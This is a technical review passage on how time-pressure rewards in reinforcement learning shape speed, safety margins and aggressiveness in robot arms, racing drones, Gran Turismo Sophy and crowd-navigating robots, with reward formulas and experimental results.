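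In *SpeedAug*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2025) first trained robot arm policies to imitate human demonstrations at a range of speeds, then continued with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for success and a discount factor below 1. In simulation, the arms became two to three times faster and still succeeded more than 99% of the time. A real arm that put blocks in a box went from 11.4 to 20.8 blocks per minute after 16 minutes of practice, and people did not have to intervene more often per block. The arm learned to lift and carry the blocks quickly but approach them carefully. The reward had no term for care, but a missed grasp delays the reward or loses it, and this was apparently enough to make the arm careful.

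Other real robot arms have also become both faster and more reliable. *RL-100* (2025) used a small penalty for each step and another for jittery actions, and reports that across eight tasks its robots succeeded more often and finished faster than people operating them by remote control. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict how many steps remained until success and used it to identify the actions that made the most progress. On some of their hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, the robots completed more than twice as many attempts per hour and failed about half as often. Their training also included corrections from people, so the time-based signal explains only part of the improvement.

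Time pressure can make an arm more reliable in these tasks because most mistakes add steps, and each extra step lowers the arm's return. An arm that drops a shirt, for example, has to pick it up again. But hitting the table too hard adds no steps unless something breaks or a person stops the robot. Nam and colleagues measured success, time and the length of the arm's path, none of which would show whether the faster arm also hit things harder.

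## Racing drones

In drone racing, a human pilot or a computer program flies a four-rotor drone (a quadrotor) through a series of gates in a fixed order, and the fastest time wins. A drone that clips a gate usually crashes, whereas a robot arm that hits a table too hard can often continue its task. Researchers have counted the crashes of planned and learned controllers on the same track, so racing allows an unusually direct comparison between minimum-time control and agents trained to finish quickly.

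### Planning the fastest lap

A quadrotor's rotors push only along the drone's upward axis, so the drone has to tilt to accelerate sideways, which it does by running some rotors harder than others. In *CPC*, Foehn and Scaramuzza (2020) developed a method for computing the fastest flight through a list of gates within these limits. The method chooses when the drone reaches each gate together with the route, whereas earlier planners needed those times fixed in advance. In the resulting plans, the rotors drop below full thrust only to turn the drone. Foehn and Scaramuzza treat such a plan as an upper bound on performance and say that a drone cannot follow it robustly.

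Foehn, Romero and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight*, then flew plans of this kind on a real drone. They planned for a thrust of 3.3 times the drone's weight, although it could produce about 4 times. Its laps took 6.12 s on average, while the best lap by either of two professional pilots took 6.39 s. Foehn and colleagues explain that the fastest possible plan "leaves no control authority", so even a tiny disturbance could make the rest of the route impossible to fly. They describe choosing how far to stay below the drone's limits in a competition as a problem of risk management.

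Their planned lap times show how much the margin slows the drone. A plan for a thrust of 2.5 times the weight takes 7.14 s, and one for 3.6 times takes 5.81 s. Over this range the lap time is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the thrust, as the travel time is for the mass on a line. If the trend continues, a plan at the full ratio of 4 would take about 5.5 s, so holding back 17.5% of the thrust made the lap about 10% longer.

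The drone needed the margin because it typically strayed about 0.7 m from the planned path. Foehn and colleagues attribute the error to uncorrected delays, a low-level controller tuned for human pilots, and an air resistance model that researchers had checked only at speeds up to 5 m/s.

### A learned policy against two planners

In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) compared three controllers on the same track. One computed the fastest plan at full thrust and tracked it, repeatedly correcting the drone back to where the plan said it should be at that moment. Another, called contouring control, followed a path without a fixed timetable, balancing progress along the path against distance from it. The third was a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a progress reward:

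r = d − d′ − 0.01 · (rate of rotation)

Here d and d′ are distances to the centre of the next gate. The drone receives −10 for a collision and +10 for finishing the episode. Its total reward for progress towards a single gate is the same at any speed, but the track is a loop and these episodes have a maximum length, so a faster drone passes more gates and collects more reward.

The researchers tested each controller from 50 starting positions in two simulators. The nominal simulator used the simple physics that all three controllers were based on, and the realistic one modelled the airflow around the rotor blades. They also flew a real drone. The table gives average lap times and the share of successful runs.

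| Test | Tracking the fastest plan | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The learned policy was 4% slower in the nominal simulator but far more reliable everywhere. Even the nominal test included a 40-millisecond delay and random changes in thrust and drag, none of which the plan allowed for. The planner's 44% there is therefore evidence that the plan was brittle, not that it failed under the conditions it was designed for. On the real drone, the tracking controller crashed immediately after launch.

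A planner that kept a margin would have been a fairer comparison. Song and colleagues mention that Foehn and colleagues flew 6.12 s laps on this track without crashing. The learned policy's 5.35 s is much faster, but the two drones probably differed in their ratio of thrust to weight. By the square-root rule, a lap of 4.9 s requires a thrust of about 5 times the weight. On such a drone, a plan that held back 17.5% of the thrust would take roughly 5.4 s, about as long as the learned policy took. Learning may therefore have saved less time than the comparison suggests, although the policy learned its margin without anyone tuning it at the track.

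Song and colleagues also built a much more powerful drone, with a thrust of up to 12 times its weight, and trained a policy to use the whole range. It reached full throttle, 108 km/h and more than 12 g, and completed 15 laps in five flights without a crash. One of those flights used an old battery whose voltage dropped sharply. The flying was aggressive but didn't appear to be risky or brittle. Fifteen laps is a small sample, though, and a policy that crashed on 18% of laps would still complete all 15 about one time in 20.

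In time trials, a policy of this kind also beat three champion human pilots. It flew a shorter path than they did and passed closer to the edges of the gates. Song and colleagues attribute the closer passes partly to the motion-capture cameras around the arena, which gave the policy a nearly exact position for the drone.

### Changing only the objective

The three controllers differed in both how they were optimised and what they were optimised for. Song and colleagues separated the effects of these differences with two further experiments.

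The learning algorithm was first given the planner's objective, which was to stay close to the fastest plan. The resulting policy tracked the plan slightly less closely than the conventional controller. Both flew the lap in 4.9 s in the nominal simulator but failed in the realistic one, so reinforcement learning by itself did not prevent the failure.

They then kept the learning algorithm fixed and trained one policy to track the plan and another on the progress reward, both without random variation in the simulated physics. The policy trained on progress flew closer to the centre of each gate. It passed every gate in both simulators, while the tracking policy failed in the realistic one.

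Both objectives were meant to produce the fastest lap, so the goal of speed alone cannot explain the difference. One likely cause is that the tracking objective follows a timed plan. When a real drone falls behind, this objective rewards it for catching up, even if that means cutting a corner or attempting a maneuver it lacks the thrust for. The progress reward has no timetable, so a delayed drone continues from where it is. The progress reward also included a collision penalty, while the tracking objective measured only deviation from the plan. The experiment changed the timetable and the penalty together, so it can't show how much of the extra room at the gates came from each.

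### Why the learned drones keep away from the edges

Part of the extra room may come from an inaccuracy in the progress reward. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained drones with nearly the same reward to fly a figure of eight through seven gates, each 1.5 m wide. Their fastest learned policies took 1.6 s per lap in simulation, while they calculated that the fastest possible lap took 1.07 s. Most of the difference came from the route. When they required the calculated lap to pass through the centre of every gate, it took 1.53 s.

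The reward measures progress by distance to the centre of the gate. A drone that cuts a corner half a metre inside the centre earns no reward for the last half metre, and it starts the next leg closer to the next gate, with less progress left to earn. A shorter lap therefore earns less reward. The reward favours closing distance quickly, which usually, but not always, goes with a fast lap. In real flights of the larger drone, the policy with the highest reward passed 46 or 47 gates in 12 seconds, while a policy with a slightly lower reward passed 48 or 49.

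Ferede and colleagues regard this as a flaw and suggest rewards that would encourage drones to fly closer to the edges, but the flaw made the drones safer. A reward that measured lap time exactly would probably produce faster drones with smaller safety margins, so the reliability of these policies is only partial evidence of how agents behave when they minimise time.

### Six controllers in Abu Dhabi

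Song and colleagues' drones relied on cameras around the arena. At a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the organisers allowed no outside help, and each drone had to navigate with one camera and a unit that measures acceleration and rotation. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, built at Delft University of Technology. It flew two laps through 11 gates in 16.56 s, reached 100 km/h and beat three human world champions in knockout races.

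The team trained six controllers and named each after its fastest real-world time, so M17 took about 17 seconds and M23 about 23. The rewards combined progress with a bonus for each gate and several penalties, and all six subtracted 10 for a crash. The table compares five of the controllers.

| Controller | Speed cap in the reward | Bonus per gate | Gate opening in training | Random variation of most physical parameters |
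|---|---|---|---|---|
| M17 | 99 m/s | 10 | 0.45 m | ±40% |
| M18 | 99 m/s | 1 | 0.50 m | ±40% |
| M19 | 99 m/s | 1 | 0.45 m | ±50% |
| M22 | 10 m/s | 0 | 0.40 m | ±50% |
| M23 | 10 m/s | 1.5 | 0.40 m | ±50% |

The fastest controller, M16, came from training M17 further, with wider simulated openings at most gates and less variation in some parameters. The simulated openings were still smaller than the real ones, which were 1.5 m wide. This partly made up for the drone's width, since the simulator treated the drone as a single point, but it also forced every controller to keep well away from the frame.

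The speed cap limits how much progress counts on each step:

counted progress = min(d − d′, v_max · Δt)

where Δt is the length of a step. No drone on this track came near 99 m/s, so M17, M18 and M19 effectively had no cap. With a cap of 10 m/s, a drone that flies towards the gate at 20 m/s earns no more progress reward per second than one that flies at 10.

A speed cap helped the mass on a line very little, because the mass still braked at full force. It helps a drone that has to turn more. The sideways acceleration in a turn is v²/R, where v is the drone's speed and R is the turn's radius, so halving the speed cuts the acceleration to a quarter. A turn with a radius of 8 m takes 50 m/s², about 5 g, at 20 m/s but 12.5 m/s² at 10 m/s, so the capped drone has thrust to spare in every turn.

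Bahnam and colleagues report a clear trade-off between speed and robustness. M23 succeeded in 38 of its 43 flights (88.4%), and most of its mishaps came from development or hardware problems. M17, which won the time trial, succeeded in 5 of 7. These are too few flights to confirm the trade-off. If the two controllers were equally reliable, M17 would still have at least two of the seven failures about a quarter of the time. The faster controllers also differed from the slower ones in several settings, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of speed.

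The faster controller was a sensible choice under the competition's rules, even if it crashed more. In the time trial, each team had 15 minutes and only its fastest time counted, so a crash meant losing an attempt and perhaps having to repair the drone. A controller that finishes 5 flights in 7 has a 98% chance of finishing at least once in three tries. Human pilots often failed too. In most of the knockout heats, only one of the two competitors recorded a time, and in the final neither did.

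### When speed defeats the sensors

In simulation, all six controllers succeeded about 90% of the time, even when every physical parameter varied by up to 30%. Simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates matched less closely. In simulation, the controller received the drone's exact position, whereas the real drone had to estimate its position, and the estimate sometimes failed.

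Both of M17's crashes happened because the accelerometer passed its limit of 16 g. The controller could accelerate the drone at up to 7 g, and vibration and noise pushed the reading over the limit. The sensor then gave erratic values, sometimes with extreme errors, instead of holding at 16 g. Within moments the position estimate went wrong, and the drone flew into a gate. The accelerometer passed its limit mostly in the split-S, a dive from an upper gate back through the one beneath it, and in a sharp turn taken at high speed.

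The time pressure contributed to these crashes, since only fast, forceful flying pushed the sensor past its limit. But in training, a simulated flight at 7 g left the position estimate as accurate as hovering did, so the reward gave the controller no reason to avoid such forceful flying. The walking robots' training likewise didn't account for motor heat.

Bahnam and colleagues solved the problem without slowing the drone. An onboard program predicts the acceleration from the motor speeds and a model of the drone, and uses the prediction whenever it differs from the sensor reading by more than 22 m/s². M17 finished two of four flights without this correction and all three flights with it. Three flights are weak evidence, but the researchers also replayed recordings of the crashes, and the corrected estimate followed the drone's true path into the gate.

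Other projects by the Delft group dealt with the same sensor problem in different ways. Ferede and colleagues found that vibration from the propellers pushed their accelerometer past 16 g, so they mounted the flight controller on soft gel pads. Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025), in *SkyDreamer*, trained a policy that flies from camera images and dropped the accelerometer.

High acceleration also damaged the camera signal. The long camera cables on the Abu Dhabi drones bent under load and touched other electronics, and the interference corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. Two of those flights ended in crashes. In one, the drone flew more than 25 m without a usable image and passed through a gate before hitting the next one.

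An early policy of Bahnam and colleagues switched almost entirely between minimum and maximum motor commands, which overheated the motors. Verraest and colleagues, whose first policies did much the same, say this can burn motors out. Both teams then penalised abrupt changes in the commands, one through the reward and the other through the training objective. M16 and M17 had this penalty and the four slower controllers did not, so the penalty evidently didn't prevent the fastest laps.

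### What a crash costs the agent

Most of these rewards include a penalty for crashing, usually 10. Verraest and colleagues left it out. In their experiments, the penalty hindered learning and gave no benefit over ending the episode after a crash, which already takes away any reward the drone would have earned later.

The size of this implicit penalty depends on the discount factor. Verraest and colleagues used γ = 0.997 with 90 steps per second, so a crash loses the agent about 333 steps of reward, which is what it earns in 3.7 seconds of flying. That is slightly more than one lap's reward on their small test track, where a lap took about 3.3 seconds.

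The indifference point follows from the same numbers. A riskier line that saves 0.1 s brings all later rewards forward by 9 steps. The agent gains from it as long as the chance of a crash is below

1 − 0.997⁹ ≈ 2.7%

With γ = 0.99, the agent would accept a risk of 8.6% for the same tenth of a second.

A crash penalty of 10 often adds little to what the agent already loses by crashing. In the simulations of Ferede and colleagues, the fastest policy for the larger drone earned about 99 over a 12-second episode. If it crashed halfway through, it would lose about 37 in discounted future reward, and the penalty would raise the loss to 47. This fits the finding that the penalty made no useful difference. The penalty also hindered learning, possibly because it discouraged the agent from approaching gates at all early in training, when most flights end in a collision, as Song and colleagues note.

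Ending the episode works as a penalty only because these drones would otherwise earn positive rewards on average, unlike an agent that loses 1 on every step.

### Training for a drone that might be weaker

A policy trained in a single fixed simulation can rely on details that are wrong for the real drone. The standard remedy is domain randomisation, which randomly changes the simulated drone's parameters, such as thrust, drag and motor delay, at the start of each training episode. The policy usually can't observe the new values, so it has to learn a way of flying that works for all of them.

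Ferede and colleagues tested how much randomisation helps. They kept the reward and the network fixed and trained policies with each parameter either unvaried or varied by up to 10%, 20% or 30%. They flew each policy three times on a real drone for up to 12 seconds. The table gives the results for the larger of their two drones.

| Random variation | Average speed in simulation | Crashes in simulation | Gates passed by the real drone |
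|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.3 m/s | 2.0% | 8–13 |
| 10% | 10.5 m/s | 1.5% | 46–47 |
| 20% | 10.0 m/s | 0.3% | 48–49 |
| 30% | 8.0 m/s | 0.1% | 41–42 |

The policy trained without randomisation was the fastest in simulation and crashed in only 2% of its 1,000 simulated runs, but it could not fly the real track. Like the full-force plan for the mass, it was aggressive and brittle but carried little risk under the conditions it was trained for. A policy trained under the same time pressure with only 10% randomisation flew the real track every time.

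Randomising the strength of the simulated drones makes a policy keep some thrust in reserve. A racing line that needs full thrust makes the weaker drones crash, so a slower line can earn more reward on average. A planner keeps a reserve for the same reason when the brakes are sometimes weak.

This experiment only partly separates the effect of training from the effect of the reward. It shows that better training can prevent the failure without changing the objective. But Ferede and colleagues did not train a slow policy without randomisation, so it is unclear whether the errors in the simulation would have mattered at lower speeds. Song and colleagues' progress policy also had no randomisation, and it coped with the realistic simulator. It sent its commands through a separate controller that stabilised the drone, whereas Ferede and colleagues' network set the motors directly, which may leave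 it more exposed to errors in the model.

Randomisation also protects only against the differences it includes. Ferede and colleagues used two drones, one with roughly twice the relative thrust of the other. Even with 30% variation, policies trained for one drone crashed in nearly every simulated run on the other. A policy trained on a range wide enough to cover both could fly either, though more slowly than most of the policies trained for a single drone. Varying thrust and drag, however widely, would not have prepared M17 for a failing accelerometer.

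A drone can keep a smaller reserve if it can measure what its motors can do. Verraest and colleagues' policy has a memory and estimates the drone's properties during flight. It has a good estimate of the maximum motor speed within about a second, before the drone reaches the first gate. In one test, a draining battery lowered the maximum motor speed by about 30%, beyond the range used in training. The policy's estimate followed the decline, and the drone adjusted its path and finished all five laps. In 15 flights on three small tracks, the drone completed 75 laps without crashing, at up to 6 g in a space about 6 m across. The adaptive controllers for hard disks worked on the same principle.

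### Obstacles and unfamiliar tracks

Two studies from 2026 changed the course instead of the drone. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) placed obstacles at random between the gates. Their drone sees them through a depth camera. Besides progress, the reward gives 5 for each gate and −4 for a crash, so a crash subtracts less than a gate adds. A further term penalises closeness to the nearest object on every step:

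penalty = 0.01/(distance + a small constant)

The closeness penalty is about 0.01 per step at 1 m and up to ten times as much at 10 cm. With the full reward, the drone succeeded in all 10 simulated trials on each of three tracks. Without the closeness penalty, success fell to 37% on average, even though the crash penalty remained. A penalty given only on impact apparently taught the policy too little about avoiding crashes in clutter.

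The order of training mattered even more. Sun and colleagues first trained the policy to fly slowly on an empty track, then slowly among obstacles, and finally at full speed among denser obstacles. When they skipped the first two stages and trained on the full task from the start, the policy never completed a lap. The final task was the same in both cases, so the problem was in how the policy learned.

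Faster flight did not come with more crashes in these comparisons. An earlier method, without the closeness penalty or the staged training, took 5.4 s on an S-shaped track and succeeded in 3 of 10 trials, while the new policy took 3.4 s and succeeded in all 10. The real drone, flying at up to 8 m/s, also succeeded in all nine trials. In simulation, however, the new policy's success rate fell to 70–80% with five obstacles between each pair of gates, and to 60–80% when the gates moved by up to a metre. The policy could not fly new track layouts.

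Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) worked on that last problem in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*. Policies trained on a single track completed none of their test laps on unfamiliar tracks. These policies had in effect memorised a route. One crashed when the researchers added a gate on the path it already flew, even though the gate required no change of course.

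They then trained a single policy on many generated tracks at once, replacing each track when the policy stopped improving on it. This policy succeeded in 69.8% of its attempts on unfamiliar tracks in simulation, and it completed all four test tracks with a real drone. In simulation, its laps on those four tracks took 9% to 37% longer than those of policies trained specially for each track, so some of the specialized policies' speed evidently came from knowing the track.

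Slower flying did not produce the same benefit. An earlier method, Environment as Policy, also trained on changing tracks, and Green and colleagues limited its thrust to help it cope with unfamiliar tracks. Its laps took about 60% longer than the new policy's on the three test tracks it could finish, but it succeeded in only 2.4% of attempts on unfamiliar tracks.

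## Racing cars and crowd robots that share space with others

A drone that races alone mainly endangers itself. Near other drones, cars or people, rushing can also harm others, and an agent learns to avoid that harm only if its training discourages it. The Delft team's racing drone had no such training. It won three of the four events in Abu Dhabi but finished third in a race between four autonomous drones, although it flew more than twice as fast as the slowest. Bahnam and colleagues attribute the third place to the lack of collision avoidance. Their reward penalised crashes but had no term for other drones.

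### What Gran Turismo Sophy earned and lost

Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, trained an agent to race against people. GT Sophy drives in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation game, and chooses its steering, throttle and braking ten times a second. Its reward is a weighted sum of these terms:

| Term | What it measures on each step |
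|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the track's centre line, or nothing while off the course |
| Off-course penalty | Time off the course, multiplied by the square of the speed |
| Wall penalty | Time touching a wall, multiplied by the square of the speed |
| Tyre-slip penalty | How far the tyres slide away from the direction they point in |
| Passing bonus | Metres gained on each nearby opponent, negative if the opponent gains |
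| Any-collision penalty | A fixed amount for touching another car, whoever caused it |
| Rear-end penalty | The square of the speed difference when the agent hits a car in front |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | A fixed extra amount for contact that was probably the agent's fault |

The unsporting-collision penalty applied only at the Circuit de la Sarthe, the Le Mans track, where the cars exceed 300 km/h. Training there left out the tyre-slip penalty and based the penalty for leaving the course on speed instead of speed squared.

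As with the racing drones, the time pressure comes from a reward for progress in episodes of limited length, here up to 150 seconds. The discount factor of 0.9896 per step adds to this pressure, because it halves the value of a reward for every 6.6 seconds of delay.

Rewarding progress alone made the agent too cautious to race. Behind a fast opponent, it learned to follow and collect its reward without risking a collision. The passing bonus corrected this, but it could also reward collisions. It is based on the metres gained on any opponent from 40 m ahead to 20 m behind. If the agent bumps a car 10 m ahead and that car spins and drops 20 m behind, the agent gains 30 m and earns the same bonus as for a clean pass. A light bump may barely slow the agent, so without a collision penalty the reward could favour knocking opponents off the road.

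### Why one collision penalty was not enough

Racing rules allow some contact, and human stewards decide which driver, if any, deserves a penalty. They consider the context, including how the contact affected the other car. The game's signal to the agent showed only that two cars had touched.

Wurman and colleagues tried to base penalties on who was to blame for a collision. As these rules became more detailed, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. One possible reason is that penalising only blameworthy contact leaves all other contact unpenalised, so the agent can learn to exploit whatever the rule misses. The researchers therefore penalised every collision, whoever was at fault.

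Simply raising this penalty made the agent very timid at the Sarthe. Other drivers can cause a collision too, so the surest way to avoid the penalty is to stay away from them. The unsporting-collision penalty let the researchers discourage bad driving more strongly without penalizing all close racing so heavily. It applied when the agent hit an opponent from behind or from the side on a straight, and to any collision in a curve unless the opponent had hit the agent from behind.

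To test the collision penalties, Wurman and colleagues removed parts of them and ran ten seven-lap races at the Sarthe with each resulting policy. The cars became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike. The rewards for speed and passing had not changed, so this is good evidence that leaving out penalties for harming others makes an agent rewarded for speed more aggressive.

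The agent's behavior also depended on its opponents in training. An agent trained only against the game's slower built-in drivers became too aggressive, while one trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive. Racing only against copies of itself left the agent unprepared for people, who may brake a fraction of a second earlier. If a car slows by 30 m/s for a corner and the car behind starts braking 0.2 seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by 6 m. An agent that follows more closely than that may race well against its copies but hit a human driver. To prevent this, the researchers trained the agent against a mixture of opponents.

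### A lost race and a rematch

On 2 July 2021, GT Sophy beat three top drivers in solo time trials by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds a lap. Four copies of it then raced a team of four other leading drivers on three tracks, but their speed was not enough to win in traffic, and they lost 86 points to 70.

The researchers then improved the training regime and the mix of opponents, enlarged the network, and made small changes to the observations and rewards. GT Sophy's team won the rematch on 21 October by 104 to 52. Because so much had changed, we can't tell how much the new rewards contributed to the win.

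The winning cars still received two penalties for excessive contact at the Sarthe, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings. The start was especially difficult because all eight cars accelerated together into a tight chicane. Wurman and colleagues used one policy for the first 2,100 metres, because test drivers found it acceptable at the start, and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. Even so, the leading GT Sophy car collided with a human driver in the chicane and fell to last place before recovering to win.

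People also helped make the agent polite by choosing among the thousands of policies that training produced. A committee compared the policies' speed and collisions, watched videos, and had test drivers race against the best candidates. The reward made courteous policies more likely, but the committee could still reject any that drove rudely.

GT Sophy still showed some impatience. It took the first chance to pass on a straight, even when this left the opponent room to pass it back. It also fought to pass drivers who were about to serve a penalty, when a person might have waited for them to slow down. Discounting may partly explain this, since a reward 20 seconds away counts for only 12% of its full value.

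### A reward for walking through a crowd

Pedestrians haven't agreed to race, and no steward protects them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots at MIT to reach their goals as soon as possible without hitting each other. They called the method CADRL. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, a different team at EPFL in Lausanne, used the same kind of reward for a robot among people:

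r = −0.25 if the robot touches someone
r = −0.1 + d/2 if the smallest gap d is less than 0.2 m
r = 1 when it reaches the goal
r = 0 otherwise

The second line is a comfort penalty, which falls from 0.1 near contact to zero at a gap of 20 cm. (The 2016 paper prints a minus sign before d/2, which would make the penalty grow with the gap and is probably a misprint.)

The reward has no term for time, so the pressure to hurry comes from discounting. Both teams multiply a reward received after t seconds by γ^(t·v), where v is the robot's preferred speed in metres per second. The Lausanne team set γ to 0.9, so at a preferred speed of 1 m/s, each second of delay reduces the value of the goal by 10%, which is strong pressure for a robot moving among people.

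Suppose a safe route takes 10 seconds, and a riskier one takes 9 but may end in a collision after 5. With a collision probability q, the two are equally good when

(1 − q) · 0.9⁹ − q · 0.25 · 0.9⁵ = 0.9¹⁰

The indifference point is q = 7%, so an agent that maximises this reward would take a 5% chance of hitting someone to avoid a one-second delay. To lower the indifference point to 0.1%, the designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 0.25 to about 65.

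Far from the goal, the comfort penalty outweighs the loss from a one-second delay. One step at a distance of 10 cm from a person reduces the reward by 0.05, while adding a second to a 10-second trip reduces it by about 0.035. But a robot one second from the goal loses 0.09 by taking a second longer, so the same reward gives it a stronger incentive to squeeze past someone at the end of a trip.

The robot has no incentive to leave more than 20 cm of room. In one of the MIT team's test cases, the simulated robots kept more than 40 cm apart early in training, but the gap shrank to the 20 cm set in the reward as they learned to save time. This behavior is aggressive, although the robots were doing what the reward specified.

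### How often the robots hit people

The Lausanne team compared five methods in 500 simulated crossings each. Everyone started near the edge of a circle 8 m across and headed for the opposite side. One method, ORCA, is a set of fixed rules under which each person or robot takes part of the responsibility for avoiding a collision. The other four are learned, including the team's own, SARL and LM-SARL.

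| Method | Success | Collisions | Time | Time spent within 0.2 m of someone | Collisions when people ignored the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 99% | 0% | 12.29 s | 0% | 57% |
| CADRL | 94% | 3% | 10.82 s | 10% | 22% |
| LSTM-RL | 98% | 2% | 11.29 s | 5% | 3% |
| SARL | 99% | 1% | 10.58 s | 2% | 0% |
| LM-SARL | 100% | 0% | 10.59 s | 3% | 0% |

The learned methods used the same reward but differed in how their networks combined information about several people. CADRL processes people one at a time, while SARL and LM-SARL learn which people matter most and weigh them together. LM-SARL also accounts for how people will move around each other. SARL and LM-SARL were faster than CADRL and spent much less time close to people. Under this reward, a considerable risk of collision could be worth taking to save time, but a robot that anticipated the crowd well rarely had to take it.

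In one scene the researchers examined, CADRL passed people aggressively in the middle of the crowd, while LSTM-RL slowed down sharply for about four seconds. In another, two people were about to cross the robot's path, but CADRL and LSTM-RL both favoured high speeds toward the goal. SARL slowed down, and LM-SARL turned to pass behind the people. These scenes show that the robots could cut in front of people, but they don't show how often this happened.

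The last column of the table suggests that some methods depended on people getting out of the way. CADRL hit someone in 3% of trips when people reacted to it and in 22% when they did not. This comparison is imperfect because the researchers also removed the comfort penalty in the tests where people ignored the robot.

### Expecting others to give way

The MIT team found a more direct form of this problem in simulated robots that trained in pairs, both following the same policy. Without an extra penalty, a robot would often drive straight at its goal, leaving the other to yield. This saved it time but delayed the other robot, and its own reward didn't count that delay.

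Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted 0.1 from the training value when one robot took less than a second longer than its ideal time and the other took over two seconds longer. They call this change crucial for discouraging aggressive behaviour. It makes the first robot's objective depend partly on the other robot's delay, but they don't report collision rates or travel times without it.

*Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Everett and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up with real pedestrians, penalised robots for positions that break the customs of walking on the right, such as overtaking someone on the wrong side. It compared policies with and without this penalty in 200 simulated encounters. With two robots, the penalty raised the share of overtaking that followed the custom from 37% to 83%, and the share of crossing from 68% to 85%. The average time lost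 compared with a straight, unobstructed trip rose only from 0.27 to 0.31 seconds, and the average gap between the robots hardly changed.

The same study shows that small gaps can come from poor training as well as from the reward. With four robots, CADRL sometimes came within 10 cm of another robot. It was trained with only one other robot, so it could avoid its nearest neighbour by driving towards a third robot. A network trained with four robots on the same basic reward kept larger gaps and lost only slightly more time.

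The researchers then drove a vehicle with the right-hand policy through a busy university building at 1.2 m/s, about walking pace. It travelled to ten goals, on average more than 50 m apart, and about ten people a minute came within 2 m of it. They were ordinary passers-by, including students and tourists. The safety driver never had to intervene, but the researchers didn't assess whether the vehicle made people uncomfortable or slowed them down.

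In more recent simulations, people often don't react to the robot, so it can't save time by pushing through and making them yield. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) uses 20 simulated people who avoid each other but not the robot. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) raises the number of such people from 10 to 30, and every method it compares performs worse. With 30 people, the best method still collides in 12% of trips. These tests are harder than navigating most real crowds, where people usually step aside, but they show how a robot would perform if nobody noticed it.

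Denser crowds also leave a robot less room to keep its distance. *EvoPlan* (2026) tests a planner that has no learned reward in a simulated factory. With 10 pedestrians, the robot stays about 1 m away from them and has no collisions. With 50, it keeps less distance so that it can keep moving, and it averages about 2.5 collisions per run. A low collision rate in a sparse crowd is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in a dense one, yet *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds report no tests at densities beyond those seen in training.

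### The freezing robot

A robot can also be too cautious to move. Trautman and Krause (2010) describe the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. When a crowd is complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or takes needless detours, even though a person could usually get through.

Uncertainty about where people will walk is one cause. Suppose a planner keeps the robot at least 1.2 m from each person's predicted position, which rules out a circle of 4.5 m² per person. With one person for every 4 m², the circles' combined area is larger than the floor, although overlaps may leave some gaps. The circles grow as the planner looks further ahead, because the predictions become less certain.

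*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can freeze even with perfect predictions of where each person would walk if it weren't there. When people approach shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap. They would probably make room for the robot, but a planner that treats them as moving obstacles can't account for this.

The remedy is to predict the robot's and the people's movements together. Trautman and his colleagues start with a range of likely paths for everyone and make combinations less probable when two paths come close at the same time. For each pair at a distance d, they multiply the probability by

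1 − α · e^(−d/(2h²))

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model avoids closeness, and h sets the safety margin. With α = 1, the factor is 0 at contact and approaches 1 at large distances. The planner looks for the most probable combination of paths, in which people may step aside and the robot may change course. It moves the robot one step along its path, then repeats the calculation with new observations.

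### Caution in a crowded cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested a robot in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. It had to travel 6 m through ordinary customers, and the team completed 488 runs using several planners and human operators. The robot needed people to make room for it, but at first people in dense crowds barely noticed it. The researchers made it more visible by giving it a body about the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

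An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was moving to avoid a collision. These runs counted as unsafe:

| Planner | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 63% of 126 |
| Predicts people and robot together | 28% of 89 |
| The same, with several possible destinations for each person | 19% of 108 |

The planner that predicted no cooperation was the least safe of the three. It had trouble finding a path through the crowd and tried to creep along the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid collisions. The planners that predicted cooperation moved into the crowd, and people made room. The operator stayed near the robot throughout and probably influenced how people behaved, but the researchers kept conditions as similar as possible for all planners.

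Another planner drove the robot straight towards the goal at the highest speed it calculated to be safe, up to 0.3 m/s, and otherwise slowed down or stopped. It had no unsafe runs. But when the crowd was denser than about one person per 2 m², the robot stopped moving forward and waited for the crowd to thin. People may also be unable to tell whether a motionless robot is waiting for them or switched off.

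### How much time pressure a crowd robot needs

Whether waiting is a failure depends on how much the delay matters. A robot under no time pressure would wait half an hour for a room to empty rather than accept the slightest risk of a collision, so it needs some time pressure to cross a crowd that never fully clears.

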